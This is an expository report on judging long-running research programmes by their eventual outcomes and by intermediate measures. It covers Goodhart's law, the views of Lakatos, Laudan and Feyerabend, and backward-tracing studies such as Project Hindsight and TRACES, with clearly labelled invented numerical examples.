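# Judging Long-Running Research Programmes by Their Outcomes and by Intermediate Measures of Progress

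## Outcomes, intermediate measures and why they can disagree

Research evaluation means judging what research has achieved and whether it deserves more money and effort. People evaluate single papers, grants, universities and whole research programmes, which are sustained bodies of work by many people towards a shared aim. Examples of programmes include the search for cures for cancer and alignment research, which is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people.

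A programme's outcome is the change in the world it exists to bring about, such as fewer deaths from a disease. Evaluators who wait until at least some outcomes are visible carry out a retrospective assessment. Those who cannot wait rely on an intermediate measure, or proxy, which is anything they can measure before the outcome and treat as a sign of progress towards it. Counts of papers and citations are familiar examples. In clinical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. A programme can do well on its proxies and badly on its outcomes, or the reverse.

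### From inputs to outcomes

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for help. The White House's Office of Management and Budget wanted agencies to show every year that their research was becoming more efficient, preferably in terms of outcomes, and the EPA could not find a way to do it. A National Research Council committee responded in 2008 with the National Academies report *Evaluating Research Efficiency in EPA*. One of its chapters, *A Model for Evaluating Research and Development Programs*, describes how funding leads to results as a chain of steps.

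The chain starts with inputs: budget, staff, laboratories and planning. Researchers use these to produce outputs, such as papers, databases and methods. The committee divides the next stage, intermediate outcomes, into two parts. Research first yields a better body of knowledge and tools that are ready to apply, and the users of research then turn these into regulations, standards and technologies. The chain ends with ultimate outcomes, such as cleaner water and better health.

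The committee's example concerns streams in the western United States. The output was a baseline account of the streams' ecological condition. The intermediate outcome from research was a monitoring framework that would work at any scale from local to national, and the intermediate outcome from users was that states and tribes adopted a common monitoring design. The ultimate outcome was the protection and restoration of ecosystems. Different people act at each stage, and a programme can succeed at an early stage without producing the later outcomes.

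In the National Academies' *A Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science to Achieve Results* (2017), a later committee applied a similar chain to the EPA's research grants. Investigators at the University of Washington discovered that farmworkers' children had elevated exposure to azinphos-methyl, a pesticide ingredient, and the finding informed the EPA's decision to phase the chemical out. This example follows the chain as far as regulation. An improvement in the children's health would be a further link, and the committee added that the research does not produce such effects on its own.

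Intermediate outcomes let evaluators check progress along the way and can help them see the value of results that look like failure. Suppose researchers suspect that a chemical is toxic but find no evidence that it is. No regulation follows, so there is no ultimate outcome to record, yet the work has prevented an unnecessary clean-up. A good proxy can also be very close to the ultimate outcome. For a tornado-warning service, the budget office accepted the number of minutes between the warning and the tornado's arrival in place of lives saved. In most research, many more steps separate the work from its ultimate outcome.

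### An invented example

Imagine a country that funds two programmes against the same disease, with equal budgets for five years. The drug programme tests new doses and combinations of an existing medicine. Its results come quickly, and the many doctors running similar trials cite them. From the ninth year, its improved treatment prevents 100 deaths a year. The virus programme looks for a virus that might cause the disease. Few laboratories work on the question, so few people cite its papers. It finds the virus, and a vaccine that prevents 1,500 deaths a year comes into use at the start of the twenty-first year.

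| | Drug programme | Virus programme |
|---|---|---|
| Papers after 5 years | 400 | 60 |
| Citations after 5 years | 8,000 | 600 |
| Deaths prevented by the end of year 15 | 700 | 0 |
| Deaths prevented by the end of year 30 | 2,200 | 15,000 |

At five years, the drug programme is well ahead on both measures. At thirty years, the virus programme has prevented nearly seven times as many deaths. The numbers were chosen to make the rankings reverse, and we would need evidence to know how often this happens in real programmes. But the reversal doesn't require fraud or incompetence, since the citations accurately reflected what other researchers found useful at the time.

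### Why it is hard to judge by outcomes

Time lag is the interval between doing research and seeing its outcome. In the example, even an evaluator who ignored papers and counted only deaths would have backed the wrong programme at year 15. There is no standard waiting period. Writers on health policy often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice, but Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that quantify lags and found that few were comparable. Some papers measured the lag from ethical approval to publication, and others from publication to a clinical guideline. Only one followed research as far as its use in practice, and it reached 17 years by adding figures from separate studies of different stages. Lags also differ within one branch of medicine. In newborn care, research on artificial surfactant, which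 helps premature lungs to open, passed through four generations of papers in 13 years, while research on intravenous feeding took 21 years.

Attribution is the share of an outcome that evaluators credit to a given body of research. The 2008 committee's chapter *Are the Efficiency Metrics Used by Federal Research and Development Programs Sufficient and Outcome-Based?* describes what has to happen after an EPA scientist finishes work. An EPA office turns the finding into a strategy that complies with the law. Other agencies, industry and the public comment on the strategy, and a court may review it. State agencies then usually carry it out, but nothing changes until businesses and households act. The researchers control none of these steps. In the invented example, a manufacturer made the vaccine and nurses gave it, and no measurement can determine how many of the 15,000 lives saved should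 be credited to the people who found the virus.

Cozzens (2010), in *Quality of life returns from basic research*, quotes a passage arguing that infectious disease was already declining before serums, vaccines and drugs became available. If that is right, laboratory medicine can't be credited with the whole decline. Cozzens points to the more direct method of tracing a sudden drop in a particular disease to a particular vaccine. This works best when the drop is steep and comes soon after the vaccine is introduced.

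The counterfactual is what would have happened without the research. If a foreign team would have produced the same vaccine four years later, the virus programme prevented 6,000 more deaths by year 30 than the rival vaccine would have, since the rival would have prevented the other 9,000. If the foreign team was only one year behind, the historical record of deaths would be the same, but the difference would shrink to 1,500 and the drug programme would come out ahead, provided that nobody else would have run its trials.

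Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it from comparisons. The consultancy Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) covers the main techniques. Evaluators can compare how funded and unfunded groups change over the same period, or compare applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. Random allocation would be better, but a targeted search found only one evaluation of a research or innovation programme that had used it. According to a UK government study of such evaluations, funders try to pick the best applicants, who might well have done better than the rest even without the money. All these techniques need many grants or firms to compare, so they are much less useful for a whole research programme, such as cancer research, which has no counterpart to compare it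 with.

The 2008 committee concluded that measures of research efficiency based on ultimate outcomes are "neither achievable nor valid". That conclusion concerned efficiency scores for an annual budget review, but people sometimes apply it too broadly. The committee still considered ultimate outcomes important for judging whether research was relevant, and it wanted expert panels to make that judgement.

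### Why intermediate measures can mislead

The most obvious weakness of a proxy is that it may be only loosely connected to the outcome. Paper and citation counts mainly track how far findings have spread among researchers, according to *Assessing the impact of healthcare research* (2017), a systematic review of evaluation methods. A low count is especially hard to interpret. The essay *Metrics Over Merit* (2025) points out that citation scores do not distinguish work that has not been cited yet from work that is not worth citing. The virus programme at year five has this problem.

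The EPA's grants offer a small piece of evidence on how strongly citations are connected to use. Contractors searched government documents, international guidelines and the reports of non-profit bodies for 252 papers from EPA-funded research that were in the top 1 per cent by academic citations. They found 104 of them, so about two in five had visibly reached the next stage. But this does not show that citations predict use, because the contractors ran no matching search for papers with few citations.

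Validating an intermediate measure means testing whether it predicts the outcome it stands for. This requires past cases in which the outcome is known, so a field that has no outcomes yet cannot directly validate its own measures.

A second weakness appears once people start aiming at the measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording from Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*.

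The law covers several different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them. The first, which they call regressional, needs no bad behaviour at all. Write the measure M as the true goal G plus random error. Whoever selects for high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If G and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, then

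expected G = average G + r × (M − average M), where r = variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of error).

When the two variances are equal, r is one half, and a project that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better than its peers. Selecting projects by score still helps, but by less than the difference in scores.

Extremal effects arise because a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can break down at extreme values. A scientist who publishes six papers a year may well be getting more done than one who publishes three, but one who publishes 72 is not necessarily doing better still. *Gaming the Metrics?* (Meho, 2025) cites work by Ioannidis and colleagues on authors with at least 72 papers in a year, 70 per cent of whom acknowledged falling short of the standard criteria for authorship on more than a quarter of their papers. Causal effects come from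 the evaluator's own intervention. For example, a dean who tells staff to split each study into two papers doubles the count without changing the findings. Adversarial effects come from other people pursuing their own goals, such as researchers who agree to cite one another.

How much harm this does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. When huge gaps are fairly common, the very highest scores reflect the gap more than the goal. Their proof assumed that the goal and the gap are independent, which is rarely true of research. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak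 and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as extreme values are rare in both.

There is evidence of gaming in universities, though it is not conclusive. Meho looked for universities whose paper counts had surged while the share of papers led by their own staff had fallen sharply, and found 18. Their output grew by 220 to 965 per cent in five years, compared with a world average of 28 per cent, and their rates of self-citation and retraction rose. Meho treats this pattern as a warning sign that a university may be trying to climb the rankings, but accepts that some of the growth may be genuine.

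Paper counts can also rise because teams get larger. If N researchers write P papers with k authors each, the average CV lists P × k ÷ N papers. When 100 researchers write 50 papers, moving from pairs to teams of six raises the average from one paper each to three. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, examined more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions and found that recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but that output per person was flat or falling in all five fields after dividing credit among co-authors. This is evidence against the common complaint that young scientists are churning out more work than their predecessors did. It also means that a paper on a CV is a weaker sign of individual output than it was in the 1990s, whether or not anyone meant to inflate their count.

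The remaining weakness is that evaluations overlook effects that nobody measures. Whitworth and Wells (2007), in *Assessing outcomes of health and medical research*, complained that evaluations often measure what they can rather than what they should. In *Measuring research impact in medical research institutes* (2018), a researcher at an Australian institute said it did not try to measure its effect on society because that was "too long term; too difficult". A survey by Pulford and colleagues, reported in *How to improve research capacity strengthening efforts* (2023), found that only 0.5 per cent of indicators in projects that train and equip researchers measured long-term impact. Harm also tends to be left out, and a citation count does not fall when research causes it. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* (2016) repeats the National Research Council's warning that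 research can have negative effects, such as the thinning of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists created.

### Who needs a judgement, and when

RAND Europe's *Health Research Evaluation Frameworks* (2008) gives four reasons for evaluating research: to hold people to account, to steer research in a chosen direction, to let researchers show that they are worth funding, and to help managers run it. Evaluations for these purposes are needed at different times. A reviewer on a grant panel has to decide before the work begins. A budget office asks for results every year, although the National Academies committee observed that researchers can seldom plan or analyse the results of core research in one-year steps. On the figures above, a funder deciding on renewal after five years would probably close the virus programme. A finance ministry that wants to know whether a generation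 of medical research was worth the money can wait for deaths to fall.

RAND compared eight evaluation schemes and found that those with short intervals tended to measure outputs, while those with longer intervals tended to measure later effects. The sample is small, and RAND treated the pattern as only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if evaluators measure whatever is available when they have to report.

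Researchers choosing a field are in the most awkward position, because they commit years of their careers and usually have to do so early. A student who joined the virus programme at 25, in its first year, would have been 45 when the vaccine came into use.

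## Philosophical accounts of when a research programme can be judged

In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers of science argued about when scientists should give up a theory. Karl Popper had proposed in 1934 that scientists should specify in advance which observations would refute their theory. On a simple reading of Popper, they should drop the theory as soon as someone makes such an observation. Imre Lakatos thought this rule would have made scientists abandon much of the best science. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. The planets' elliptical orbits counted against Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round the sun, but scientists rejected that theory only when they had Newton's to replace it.

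### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos used "research programme" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean a series of theories that share a set of central assumptions. Cancer research contains many such programmes, and work on the idea that viruses cause some cancers would be one. His standard also concerns the growth of knowledge, so a programme could meet it without preventing any deaths.

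Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, called the central assumptions of a research programme its hard core. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, scientists working in the programme agree to keep the hard core and change something in the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions they need to derive predictions from the core. If a planet is not in its predicted position, an astronomer may question the correction for how the atmosphere bends light, or suppose that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one.

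Scientists could protect any theory in this way forever, so Lakatos set two conditions on the changes. Each new version of the theory must predict something that neither its rivals nor common knowledge would lead anyone to expect, and observation must occasionally confirm one of these predictions. A programme that meets both conditions is progressive. It is degenerating if its changes only account for facts after they are discovered, or if its new predictions keep failing. For example, supposing that an unseen planet exists is progressive if astronomers can work out where to look and then find the planet there, as they did with Neptune in 1846. If they found nothing and explained the absence with another assumption that could not be tested, the programme would be degenerating.

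In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave Halley's comet as an example of a striking success. By his account, Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did, after both men had died. He gave Marxism as an example of degeneration, because Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer and, when living standards rose, explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos gave no credit for easy confirmations of Newton's theory, such as dropped stones falling to the ground, however many there were.

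### Why the verdict comes late

Lakatos required confirmed predictions only now and then, so a period without them does not settle whether a programme is succeeding. Early failures are especially weak evidence against a programme when scientists already know that their first models are too simple. Newton started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, although his own third law ruled this out. He then let the sun and planet move round a common centre, added more planets, gave them size, and only later allowed them to pull on one another. He expected to replace each model and knew roughly how. Lakatos called such a plan for improving the theory the programme's positive heuristic.

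The importance of a result can also change long after scientists obtain it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but they treated this as one unsolved difficulty among many. It became evidence against Newton's theory only when Einstein's theory explained it better. The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind a rival that did not use molecules. That changed in 1905, when the kinetic theory explained why tiny particles jitter in a fluid. Lakatos therefore wanted people to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals for a time. He wrote of the final verdict that "one can be 'wise' only after the event".

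His most detailed example of a recovery is from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout, a physician, published an anonymous paper claiming that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. The claim was based on the idea that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms. Many measurements disagreed, including that of chlorine, which was about 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that the samples were impure and set out to overturn the accepted methods of purifying chemicals. They succeeded with one method after another, but some measured weights were still not whole numbers.

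In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, immediately replied that Stas's experiments were exact but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancies. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were really averages. He was close to the truth, but the theories of separation he built on this idea were wrong. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school, which included Frederick Soddy, found that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction, so no chemical method could have separated them. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Soddy compared the earlier chemists' careful measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles,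 some full and some partly empty.

An evaluator judging Prout's programme in 1860 would have had 45 years of evidence and a careful negative result, and would still have been wrong to write it off. Lakatos concluded that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme, but the case does not support so strong a conclusion. He admitted that he had tidied up the history, since Prout himself denied that there were any anomalies and never set out the programme that Lakatos described. The programme was rescued by a distant line of physics rather than by better purification, so a funder who stopped paying for purification in 1860 might have lost little. Lakatos also picked a programme that recovered, and we would need to know how many others, pursued just as stubbornly, never did.

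A shorter case shows how an early test can mislead. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to disappear when some radioactive atoms decay. Enrico Fermi built a theory on the idea in 1933–34, but it clashed with measurements on radium E, the source most researchers then used. Lakatos thought nobody could have detected a serious sign of progress by 1936. Physicists later found that radium E was a very unusual source, so the standard test of the theory had been unfair.

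Lakatos's circle made a similar mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts how Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, applied the method in 1974 to research on differences in IQ scores between groups. Urbach judged that the programme that explained the differences by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported rises in scores between generations that were far too large for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of its rival. Later data also revised a well-known 1986 verdict on cancer research.

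### Feyerabend's objection and the funder's problem

If a failing programme can always recover, it is unclear what anyone should do on learning that it is degenerating. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend raised this problem in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). He argued that standards applied with hindsight have practical force only if they come with a time limit, because otherwise nobody knows when to apply them. But any limit may be too short for some programme, so Lakatos's complaint about Popper would then apply to Lakatos as well. Prout's hypothesis, for example, would have failed a limit of ninety years. As Feyerabend put it, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that Lakatos was keeping his standards only as a "verbal ornament".

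Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they do not deny its poor record. Taking a risk is rational, he wrote, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He wanted scientists to keep a public record of rival programmes' scores.

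Such a record would be useful to a funder if it were dated, because the difference between predicting a fact and accommodating it depends on what the researchers had committed to before they knew the result. A funder could require them to write down their predictions before each major experiment, report failures as well as successes, and log every later change to the theory. When the grant came up for renewal, a panel could count how many predictions had come true and how many explanations the researchers had added after they knew the results.

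The panel would still have to decide whether to renew. Despite his distinction, Lakatos had advice for it. He wrote that research foundations should refuse money to those who stick with a degenerating programme, and that journal editors should refuse their papers. He accepted that people might dispute particular decisions and would need common sense to make them. But this advice raises Feyerabend's problem again. Lakatos expected the programme's remaining supporters to carry on mostly in private, which is possible for a theorist but not for a team that needs a clinical trial. If such a team's programme loses its funding, it will probably fail whether or not the verdict was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dilemma an open problem and reports no developed answer to it in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend.

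Feyerabend's argument shows that any time limit could end a programme that would have recovered, but it doesn't show that all limits are equally bad. A funder can accept some mistakes. Suppose ten stalled programmes cost £1 million a year each and one of them will recover within ten years, though nobody knows which. Supporting all ten for the decade costs £100 million for one recovery. That is a good price for a vaccine that saves thousands of lives, but a high one for settling a minor point of theory. To make this calculation for real programmes, the funder would need to know how often stalled programmes recover, which can't be estimated from Lakatos's histories because he hand-picked them.

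Deciding whether to abandon a research programme is easier when it has a rival. Lakatos held that the objective reason to eliminate a programme was a rival that explained its past successes and also predicted more. A funder with two programmes on the same question can compare their records and gradually move money between them.

### Laudan on solved problems

The American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a measure that evaluators can apply earlier. He judged research traditions, his term for broad sets of assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. Theories within a tradition are replaced over time, and he measured a theory's effectiveness by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the difficulties it creates. Explaining a familiar fact counts as solving a problem, so a tradition can earn credit without making surprising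 predictions.

Laudan also separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as the best one available, which he judged by how much it has solved overall. To pursue a research tradition is to work on it, which he judged by its rate of progress. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) states and criticises his rule that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it is progressing faster than any rival. Suppose an established tradition has solved 200 equally important problems, but only two in the past five years, while a newcomer has solved 12, all in those five years. A doctor should go on prescribing according to the established tradition, but a young researcher could reasonably join the newcomer, even if she doubts that its ideas are true.

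This separation helps a funder more than anything in Lakatos's reply, because a grant is a decision to pursue a theory and does not commit the funder to believing it. The funder can also assess the rate of progress at any time, without waiting for the outcome.

*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) points out that Laudan needs to count and weigh solved problems, and that there is no agreed unit for doing so. A team that divides one question into five can report five solutions. Weighting each problem by its importance would correct for this, but that importance is often clear only later. Crookes's suggestion about averages, for example, would have earned little credit in 1886. Evaluators who choose the weights therefore still rely partly on the hindsight that Laudan hoped to avoid.

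Lakatos described how a research programme can solve many problems and still fail. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, each attempt raised further problems, and Carnap and his followers solved enough of them to look busy and successful. They ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos thought they had lost sight of their original question. An evaluator who uses Laudan's measure therefore has to ask whether the solved problems still bear on the programme's aim, or whether the researchers created them along the way.

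### What each account would measure before the outcome

For Lakatos, the main intermediate measure would be the number of surprising predictions that observation has confirmed. An earlier sign is whether each new version of a theory makes any new testable prediction, which evaluators can often check as soon as the version appears. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a fact scientists already know can also count as a new prediction, if they did not design the programme to explain it. Mercury's orbit counts for general relativity in this way, because Einstein had built the theory to solve other problems. Zahar's change shortens the wait further by letting evaluators use old data, provided they can establish that scientists did not build the theory to fit them.

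Laudan would measure the weighted number of problems solved per year and compare it with the rate in rival traditions. Neither philosopher's standard counts papers or citations as progress in themselves, since a much-cited paper may only explain away a failed prediction. Feyerabend would not have endorsed any permanent measure, because he thought standards change along with theories, so no single set of rules could guide science through its whole history. An evaluator who took this seriously could still use a measure that specialists accept today, but would expect to replace it.

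Lakatos and Laudan would probably disagree about the hypothetical drug and virus programmes at year five. If the virus has not been found by then, the drug programme has solved more problems and is solving them faster, so Laudan's rule favours it unless the evaluators give enormous weight to the few problems the virus team has solved. On Lakatos's measure, the drug programme has a run of confirmed but unsurprising predictions, while the virus programme has made one bold prediction that nobody has yet confirmed. Lakatos would have protected the virus programme from rejection for a while, but he could not have told the funder how likely the team was to find the virus.

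## Studies that trace successful technologies back to the research behind them

In the 1960s, US government agencies began to use history more systematically than Lakatos, who hand-picked his cases. They wanted to find out what kinds of research had led to useful technologies and who had paid for it. Their method, backward tracing, starts from a working technology and follows its ingredients back to the research that produced them.

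### How a trace works

Project Hindsight was a US Department of Defense study of 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar and a transport aircraft. Investigators chose a recent system and, where they could, an older one that did roughly the same job. They went through the newer system part by part and listed the knowledge its designers had used that the older system's designers had not. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight Final Report* (1969) describes the procedure in detail.

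The researchers traced each piece of knowledge by asking the engineer who had used it for his source, which might be a document or a person. They traced that source back in the same way until they reached whoever had the original idea. They defined an "event" as the appearance of a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They dated each event, recorded who had paid for it and classified it. Testing a theory about nature counted as science, for example, while showing for the first time that an untried principle could perform some function counted as technology. They then added up the events to see which funders, organisations and kinds of research had contributed most.

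One of the 20 systems was LANCE, a short-range battlefield missile. In *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*, Brown discussed 57 events that contributed significantly to the missile. Forty-six were research events, including eight on aerodynamics, four on propulsion and 24 on solid-state electronics.

### Project Hindsight

One suggestion Hindsight set out to test was that the Department of Defense could cut spending on its own research and rely on work paid for by NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities.

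The teams identified 710 events and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Even among the scientists, nearly all had been working on a problem that somebody needed to solve. Only two events, about 0.3 per cent, came from research with no application in view. Engineers had seldom gained a fundamentally new way of doing something from recent science, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering named only two examples, the thermal battery and the transistor and related devices. More often, scientists had explained why an existing technique behaved as it did, which helped engineers improve it.

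In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported as their most significant result that newer weapons were better or cheaper than older ones mainly because they combined many innovations. Only 10 per cent of these innovations existed when the older weapons were being designed.

The funding result favoured the department, which had directly or indirectly supported 95 per cent of the new knowledge in the weapons, although industry and other agencies had paid for roughly 40 per cent of the country's relevant research. The comparison overstates the department's success, because the other funders were mostly not trying to improve weapons and the sample contained only military equipment.

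The result on basic science caused a dispute before the study was published. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, an early version concluded that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons. The NSF and the White House's science office expressed concern, and the published version said instead that recent science had contributed most when it was aimed at a need. By 1969 the Office was warning that Hindsight could not support valid conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. It doubted that people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier, and knew nothing about the theory of electrons in solids, could have invented the transistor.

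### The reply from the National Science Foundation

The NSF funded *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), a 1968 study by the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. Its teams traced the research behind five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen gas).

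The teams traced events back as far as the 1850s. They called research non-mission if its purpose was to understand something, without special regard for its use, and mission-oriented if its purpose was a specific application. A separate category covered development work on prototypes. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and such research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

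The ferrites trace begins in 1895 with the chemistry of crystals. It continues, with gaps of many years, through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, in public and private laboratories around the world. The number of events peaks in the 1930s with work on several types of ferrite. The trace ends with the first commercial use of ferrites, after computers arrived in the early 1950s. In some TRACES cases, knowledge also flowed from technology to science, as applied work prompted later non-mission research that proved crucial to the innovation.

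### What the time window changes

Hindsight's teams counted only events after the Second World War, so their window was about 20 years at most. In the TRACES data, a window covering the 20 years before an innovation would leave out 70 per cent of the non-mission events but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones.

Suppose a full trace finds 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. For simplicity, this example counts the other 30 as mission-oriented. The TRACES figures for 30, 20 and 10 years before the innovation then give these results.

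| Window before the innovation | Non-mission events kept | Mission-oriented events kept | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23.4 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |

Every row covers the same history, but the share of non-mission research falls from a large majority to about half. Some of the 30 events were really development work, which probably came late and so would be more likely to fall within the 20-year window. But even if the window included all 30, non-mission research would still account for 21 of 51 events, or 41 per cent.

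The window therefore explains only part of the disagreement, since it cannot account for the difference between 70 per cent and 9 per cent, let alone 0.3. Much of the rest probably comes from what the investigators chose to trace. A new missile shares most of its science with the missile before it, and Hindsight compared new systems with older ones and left out everything they had in common. The TRACES teams chose new kinds of invention, which are likely to be closer to their scientific origins.

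The two studies also categorised events differently, Hindsight mainly by the type of work and TRACES by its motive. If a chemist developed a new magnetic material out of curiosity, Hindsight's teams would have classed the work as technology under their rules, while a TRACES team could have called it non-mission research. Each TRACES team classified its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

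Investigators have to choose how far back to trace, and their choice can influence the answer. A longer window is not always better. In Hindsight's data, events became scarcer towards the early edge of the window, which suggests that going back further would have added few events of the kind its teams were looking for. However, the teams relied heavily on engineers' memories, and may have missed early events because an engineer may not think of something he learned as a student as having a source. The Office noted that engineers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had met at university or in handbooks. With no time limit, a trace would credit Newton with every missile, which would not help anyone set a research budget.

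### Heart and lung medicine, and whether a trace can be repeated

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known medical trace, *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science*, in *Science* in 1976. According to *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* (2020), they used about 200 consultants to identify the most significant advances in heart and lung medicine, then the bodies of knowledge that each advance had required, and then the key articles in each body of knowledge. Comroe and Dripps hoped that consulting so many experts would prevent any one person's bias from determining which research counted.

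A large panel reduces the influence of individual members, but it can't remove a bias they share, such as a tendency to remember the same famous papers. Disagreements can also build up from one step to the next. If a second panel agreed with 80 per cent of the first panel's choices at each of the three steps, it would select only about half of the original articles (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Smith challenged the validity of the study's findings in 1987, and so did Grant and colleagues in 2003, after trying to repeat the method.

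In a small test of the same problem, two Hindsight teams separately traced the Mark 46 torpedo. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, one team studied almost 40 per cent more events than the other, and its list contained about 90 per cent of the events on the shorter list. If the shorter list had 50 events, the longer one would have had about 70, and the teams would have agreed on 45 of the 75 different events, or 60 per cent. But the breakdown of events by funder, organisation and cost was essentially the same for both teams.

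This result is mildly reassuring about the totals, though it casts doubt on the lists. But it concerns a single torpedo, and both teams followed the same rules. Two teams that both ignore everything before 1945 will agree about the importance of old research, but they may both be wrong.

The lists were also far from complete. The Office estimated that the 710 events were between a third and a half of those a more thorough search might have found. Each team had about three months. For the C-141 transport aircraft, investigators examined only about 20 per cent of the contributions they had identified, and the Office accepted that another team might have picked a different set. The lists also depended on who kept good records. The team that studied the MINUTEMAN II missile found that companies were happy to send reports showing what they had contributed, while government laboratories had often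 lost the relevant staff and had less reason to search their files.

### Successes, weights and sponsors

Backward tracing can show that a piece of research was useful, but not which kind of research is most likely to be useful, because it leaves out the projects that contributed nothing. Suppose 90 of 1,000 applied projects and 10 of 50 curiosity-driven projects each produced one of the 100 events behind a group of weapons. A trace would attribute 90 per cent of the events to applied research, even though 20 per cent of the curiosity-driven projects contributed, compared with 9 per cent of the applied projects.

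Hindsight's investigators knew that they had studied only successes, but they could compare each type of organisation's share of the events with its share of the funding. Universities, companies and military laboratories had each produced about as many events as their funding would suggest. Other findings had no such comparison. The Office reported that the people behind the events seldom changed employers and that 94 per cent of them were married. Without the same facts about people whose ideas weren't used, we can't tell whether job stability and marriage help research or were simply normal for American engineers in their forties.

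The Office left out failures because it considered them very hard to define. Its example was NAVAHO, a missile that never entered service but supplied a great deal of technology for other weapons. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) gives a medical example. In the early 1950s, doctors tested the drug iproniazid against tuberculosis. It did not work, but some patients became unusually cheerful, and iproniazid later became the first antidepressant on the market. A study tracing antidepressants back to their origins would credit the tuberculosis trial, while an assessment of tuberculosis research would not. Tracing therefore picks up only those failures for which someone later found a use. The problem has persisted in later work. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, applied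 Hindsight's approach to the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and portable missiles, all of which the US Army had put into service.

Adding up events also treats them as equally important, so the transistor counts no more than a modest improvement to a component. Yet of the 46 research events behind LANCE, 24 concerned solid-state electronics, the field that the transistor opened up. Hindsight's 9 per cent for science amounts to about 64 of 710 events. If the transistor alone counted as 100 events, which is no more arbitrary than counting it as one, the share for science would rise to 163 out of 809, or 20 per cent.

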